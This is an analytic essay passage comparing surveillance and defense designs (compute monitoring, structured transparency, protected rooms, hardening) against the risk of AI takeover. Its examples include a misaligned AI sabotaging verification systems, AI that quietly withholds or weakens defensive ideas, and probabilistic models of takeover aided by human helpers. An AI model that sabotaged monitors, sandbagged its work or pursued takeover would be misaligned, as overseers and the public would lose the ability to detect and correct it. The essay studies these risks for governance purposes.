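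The best objection to compute monitoring is that training an AI to a given level keeps taking less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. A training run that takes 16 chips two years today would take them 27 days three years from now. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anybody could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

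They therefore want to ban research that makes training cheaper, which means watching researchers. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics, track where they work and place auditors in risky organizations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, with perhaps a few hundred of them critical to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

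Tracking the jobs of 5,000 people is far less intrusive than putting a microphone on everyone. Still, those 5,000 include the people most likely to notice that an AI is deceptive, such as the eight engineers who meet after work to discuss shutting theirs down. Compute monitoring could therefore weaken resistance among the best-informed people. The draft also includes protection for whistleblowers, which would give the engineers a way to report their suspicions. Whether they would be better or worse off depends on whether they trusted the people interviewing them.

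The treaty mainly constrains AI that nobody has trained yet. If a dangerous AI already existed, governments would also have to control the chips that run it, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. A superhuman AI might also defeat the monitoring. Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned AI deployed to protect a verification system might sabotage it, and they think it is probably futile to design methods now that would withstand superintelligence. But they also point out that inspectors with physical access to data centers can often do the job of technology that isn't ready. People can count chips and guard a power switch without AI, but they would need it to listen to a whole country.

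### One question at a time

A dog trained to find explosives can show its handler that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use this as an example of structured transparency, which means deciding in advance who may learn what, when, and how they may use it, and then enforcing that decision. If Bostrom's freedom tags worked this way, they might report only whether the wearer was building a forbidden weapon, and the engineers could talk freely while wearing them.

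Trask and colleagues list five requirements. For the tags, they would amount to the following:

- **Input privacy:** software analyzes the recordings without anybody being able to see or hear them.
- **Output privacy:** nobody can work backward from the answer to what was in the recordings.
- **Input verification:** whoever receives the answer can check that the recordings came from real tags.
- **Output verification:** they can also check that the software asked the agreed question.
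- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the question without the consent of everyone who has a say in it.

Encryption can provide some of this. With homomorphic encryption, a computer processes data without decrypting it, so neither the computer's owner nor an AI running the surveillance system could read it. This would keep a misaligned AI from learning about the engineers' meeting. In 2020, however, homomorphic encryption took a lot of computing power even for simple tasks, and analyzing live video of a whole population would take more.

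People would also have to trust the software. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) points out that privacy can conflict with the need to check whether information is accurate. The engineers worry instead that the software may report more than it should. Experts could examine it, but the engineers would have to trust the experts. Scher and Thiergart add that even cryptographic methods people trust today may be vulnerable to highly capable AI.

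A more serious problem is that the tags would still record everything, so a software update could change the question from "Is anyone building a bomb?" to "Is anyone planning to switch off the AI?" Requiring several independent parties to approve each change would help, unless they all came under the same pressure. Answers to harmless questions can also be combined to identify someone. A yes-or-no answer can halve the number of people who fit a description, so 20 well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one person in a million (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million). And when the software raises an alarm, somebody has to look at the recording to see whether the alarm is false.

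Structured transparency works best when people can say exactly what they are looking for. They can describe a man stacking glass and batteries, but it would be much harder to write a question that covered everything a superhuman AI might be preparing. Questions about chips are easier, because a data center either has or hasn't trained a model above the legal limit. Scher and Thiergart describe secure processors that could sit beside AI chips and check whether the contents of a chip's memory match the task its owner declared, without revealing secrets. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Used like this, structured transparency would let inspectors learn about AI without learning what people say.

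### Watching the watchers

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, expected cameras to spread whatever anyone did to protect privacy. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argued that what matters is who can see the footage. He imagined two cities full of cameras. In one, only the police could see the footage. In the other, every citizen could too, and there were cameras inside police headquarters.

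In Brin's second city, an official could still listen to the engineers, but they could watch him do it. If he called their employer, a journalist might see that too. This would make abuse riskier for him and help people who organize openly, because everyone would know that everyone else could see the same pictures, which is the common knowledge a protest needs. Secret organizing would become nearly impossible, and people would have to guard their words against neighbors and employers as well as the police.

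The public could also inspect the AI. If AI systems took a billion actions a day in a country of 17 million people, the citizens could check every action by spending ten minutes a day each, at ten seconds per action. Hardly anyone would keep this up for long, and most people wouldn't understand what they were reading. But they wouldn't need to rely on another AI to choose which actions they saw.

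However, people who can watch each other have very unequal power to act on what they see. An official can have the engineers he watches arrested, while the engineers can only complain about him. Their complaint matters if a court will hear it or an election is coming. Otherwise, they may see him arranging their arrest and be unable to stop it. The inequality would be greater with a superhuman AI, which could take in everything people said and respond within seconds. People would have to find the right record, understand it and agree on what to do, all while the AI watched. Mutual transparency is therefore a better check on human officials than on AI.

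### Places where nobody listens

A government could instead keep its surveillance system but exempt some conversations. Many countries already protect what people tell their lawyers. Encrypted messages would not be enough under the Panopticon, because its cameras could see the screen and a capable AI might hack the phone. A room without electronics is simpler and safer, because an AI can't listen or take part unless somebody in the room is working for it. Such a room fits the description of "sanctuary technology" in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), which is technology that provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

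The engineers could also check an empty room more easily than they could check a surveillance program. But cameras outside would show who had gone in together, and an operator willing to punish people on suspicion might need no other evidence. A room also holds only a few people. It would help them find allies and make a plan, but they would eventually have to go outside to win over a whole country.

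Dangerous people could also use the places exempt from surveillance. Suppose total surveillance would stop 19 of 20 plots, but could detect 8 of those 19 only through conversations in these places. With the exemptions, nine plots would succeed instead of one. A society might accept this if the plots were robberies, but not if each could destroy a city.

This drawback matters more if the plotters need to talk. The person Bostrom fears most can build a weapon alone, and the Panopticon would catch him by watching his hands and materials. Protecting conversations would make him only slightly harder to catch. It would help a group much more, including one whose members were knowingly working for an AI.

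In the earlier example, surveillance raised each helper's chance of exposing an AI's takeover attempt from 2 to 10 percent. Suppose giving people protected rooms to talk in lowers that chance to 5 percent, but also lets them organize again, so the chance that they fail to stop an unnoticed attempt falls from 0.9 to 0.7. If the AI needs no helpers, the rooms reduce the risk of takeover from 0.45 to 0.35. If it needs ten, they raise the risk from about 0.16 to 0.21. The case for protected rooms therefore gets stronger as AI becomes better at acting without people.

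### Armoring the sheep

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued on his website on July 10, 2025, that governments would have less reason to look for attackers if attacks were less likely to succeed. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 takes control and kills almost everybody with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the AI gains godlike powers while everybody else's defenses hardly improve. If technology is advancing that fast, he argues, people should be able to use some of it to protect themselves.

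He gives airborne disease as an example. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick tests that warn infected people to stay home by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. With all three defenses, that person would infect at most one, so measles could no longer spread.

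Buterin also expects that once everybody has AI that is good at finding security holes, software developers will fix them before attackers can get in. People would be better able to resist manipulation with the help of loyal AI running on their own devices. These defenses wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already had a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. But he says they would work only if local authorities independent of the hostile AI ran physical security, the AI couldn't hack all the defenses at once, and it didn't persuade people to stop defending themselves.

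Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". A powerful AI could subvert a centrally run defense and use it to attack, but would find it much harder to turn millions of air filters against their owners. He accepts some monitoring, and thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow down risky AI, provided that armies don't get an exemption.

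Kokotajlo replied the next day in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, agreeing that armor is better when it's possible but saying it isn't always. For example, society deals with murder by pursuing murderers, because it can't give everyone body armor. He would decide case by case. For superintelligence, he thinks the most powerful AI systems have to be aligned, even if some weaker ones aren't.

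The murder example shows that armor can't replace pursuit everywhere, but it only weakly supports total surveillance. Police catch many murderers without listening to everybody, and the threat of prison deters some people. Society also survives the murders that police fail to prevent, whereas it might not survive an AI takeover, so pursuing the AI afterward would be no use. Kokotajlo doesn't use the example to defend the Panopticon, and elsewhere in the discussion he calls for countries to regulate advanced AI together.

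Abram Demski raised what is probably the harder objection. In the scenario, people would get their defenses from AI, and all the best AI systems belong to the same coalition. If a particular defense would stop a takeover, those systems could fail to develop it or produce a version that doesn't work well. He doubts that having hundreds of AI companies would solve this, since they would all train their systems in similar ways on similar data. In Buterin's disease example, if the AI supplied tests that didn't work, the total reduction would drop from a factor of 18 to a factor of 6. Each person with measles would then still infect two or three others, so the disease would keep spreading even if the other two defenses worked perfectly.

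Tom Davidson questioned whether an AI could hold back ideas for defenses without being detected. A company could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts thought of something excellent that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect the AI and could train it not to hold back. Davidson admitted that the company probably wouldn't go to so much trouble.

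Kokotajlo replied that experts rarely agree about what is most important, so an omission would prove little. An AI could appear to work on many useful defenses while neglecting only the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden thought a company's staff could still get results if they all insisted. Kokotajlo agreed that this would differ from the situation he had imagined, in which managers trusted the AI and a few junior employees didn't.

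They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AI systems six months behind the most advanced ones would lose to them. Davidson thought a six-month gap would matter less, because building enough physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that slower AI progress would leave more time for defenses.

Scher and colleagues, like Barnett and Scher, doubt that defenses will be enough. They think some new technologies will almost certainly favor attackers, and that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may gain the advantage first. Buterin's disease calculations don't resolve this concern, and he acknowledges that his biological defenses wouldn't stop mosquito-sized drones. But defenses such as air filters can still reduce the danger, and unlike a Panopticon, they can't monitor people's conversations.

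Some AI that protects people could also monitor them, though. To protect its owner from manipulation, an AI has to know a good deal about what the owner reads and hears. If Demski is right that people can't be sure of its loyalty, they may end up buying their own surveillance device, much like a freedom tag.

### Which designs favor people

The table compares four of the five designs with a world in which nobody is watching. The fifth, protected communication, is an exemption from the Panopticon, so the table compares it with the full Panopticon.

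| Design | People's private coordination | AI's freedom to act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring | Unaffected for most people, possibly reduced among AI researchers | Much reduced on known hardware, hardly at all on hidden hardware |
| Structured transparency | Preserved if the question stays narrow and people trust the software | Reduced only for acts that somebody thought to ask about |
| Mutual transparency | Nearly impossible, though open organizing becomes easier | Reduced if people can understand what they see and act on it |
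| Protected communication | Restored for small groups that can meet in person | Somewhat greater if the AI needs human helpers |
| Hardening | Unaffected, unless the defenses listen | The same, but attacks accomplish less |

The asymmetry therefore comes mostly from aiming surveillance at people. Compute monitoring reverses it, at least while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. Mutual transparency treats everyone alike but doesn't reverse the asymmetry, because a superhuman AI would gain more than people would from seeing everything.

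Several of these designs work well together. Inspectors can count chips and ask narrow questions about how they are being used without listening to anyone's conversations. Buterin notes that much of the secure hardware people would need for defense would also help governments verify a hardware treaty. By the earlier estimate, compute monitoring might work well for only two to four years unless governments slow down research, and installing filters, tests and secure computers everywhere would take time. If those defenses aren't in place when a dangerous AI can run on a few home computers, governments will have to choose between losing track of AI and watching what people do at home.
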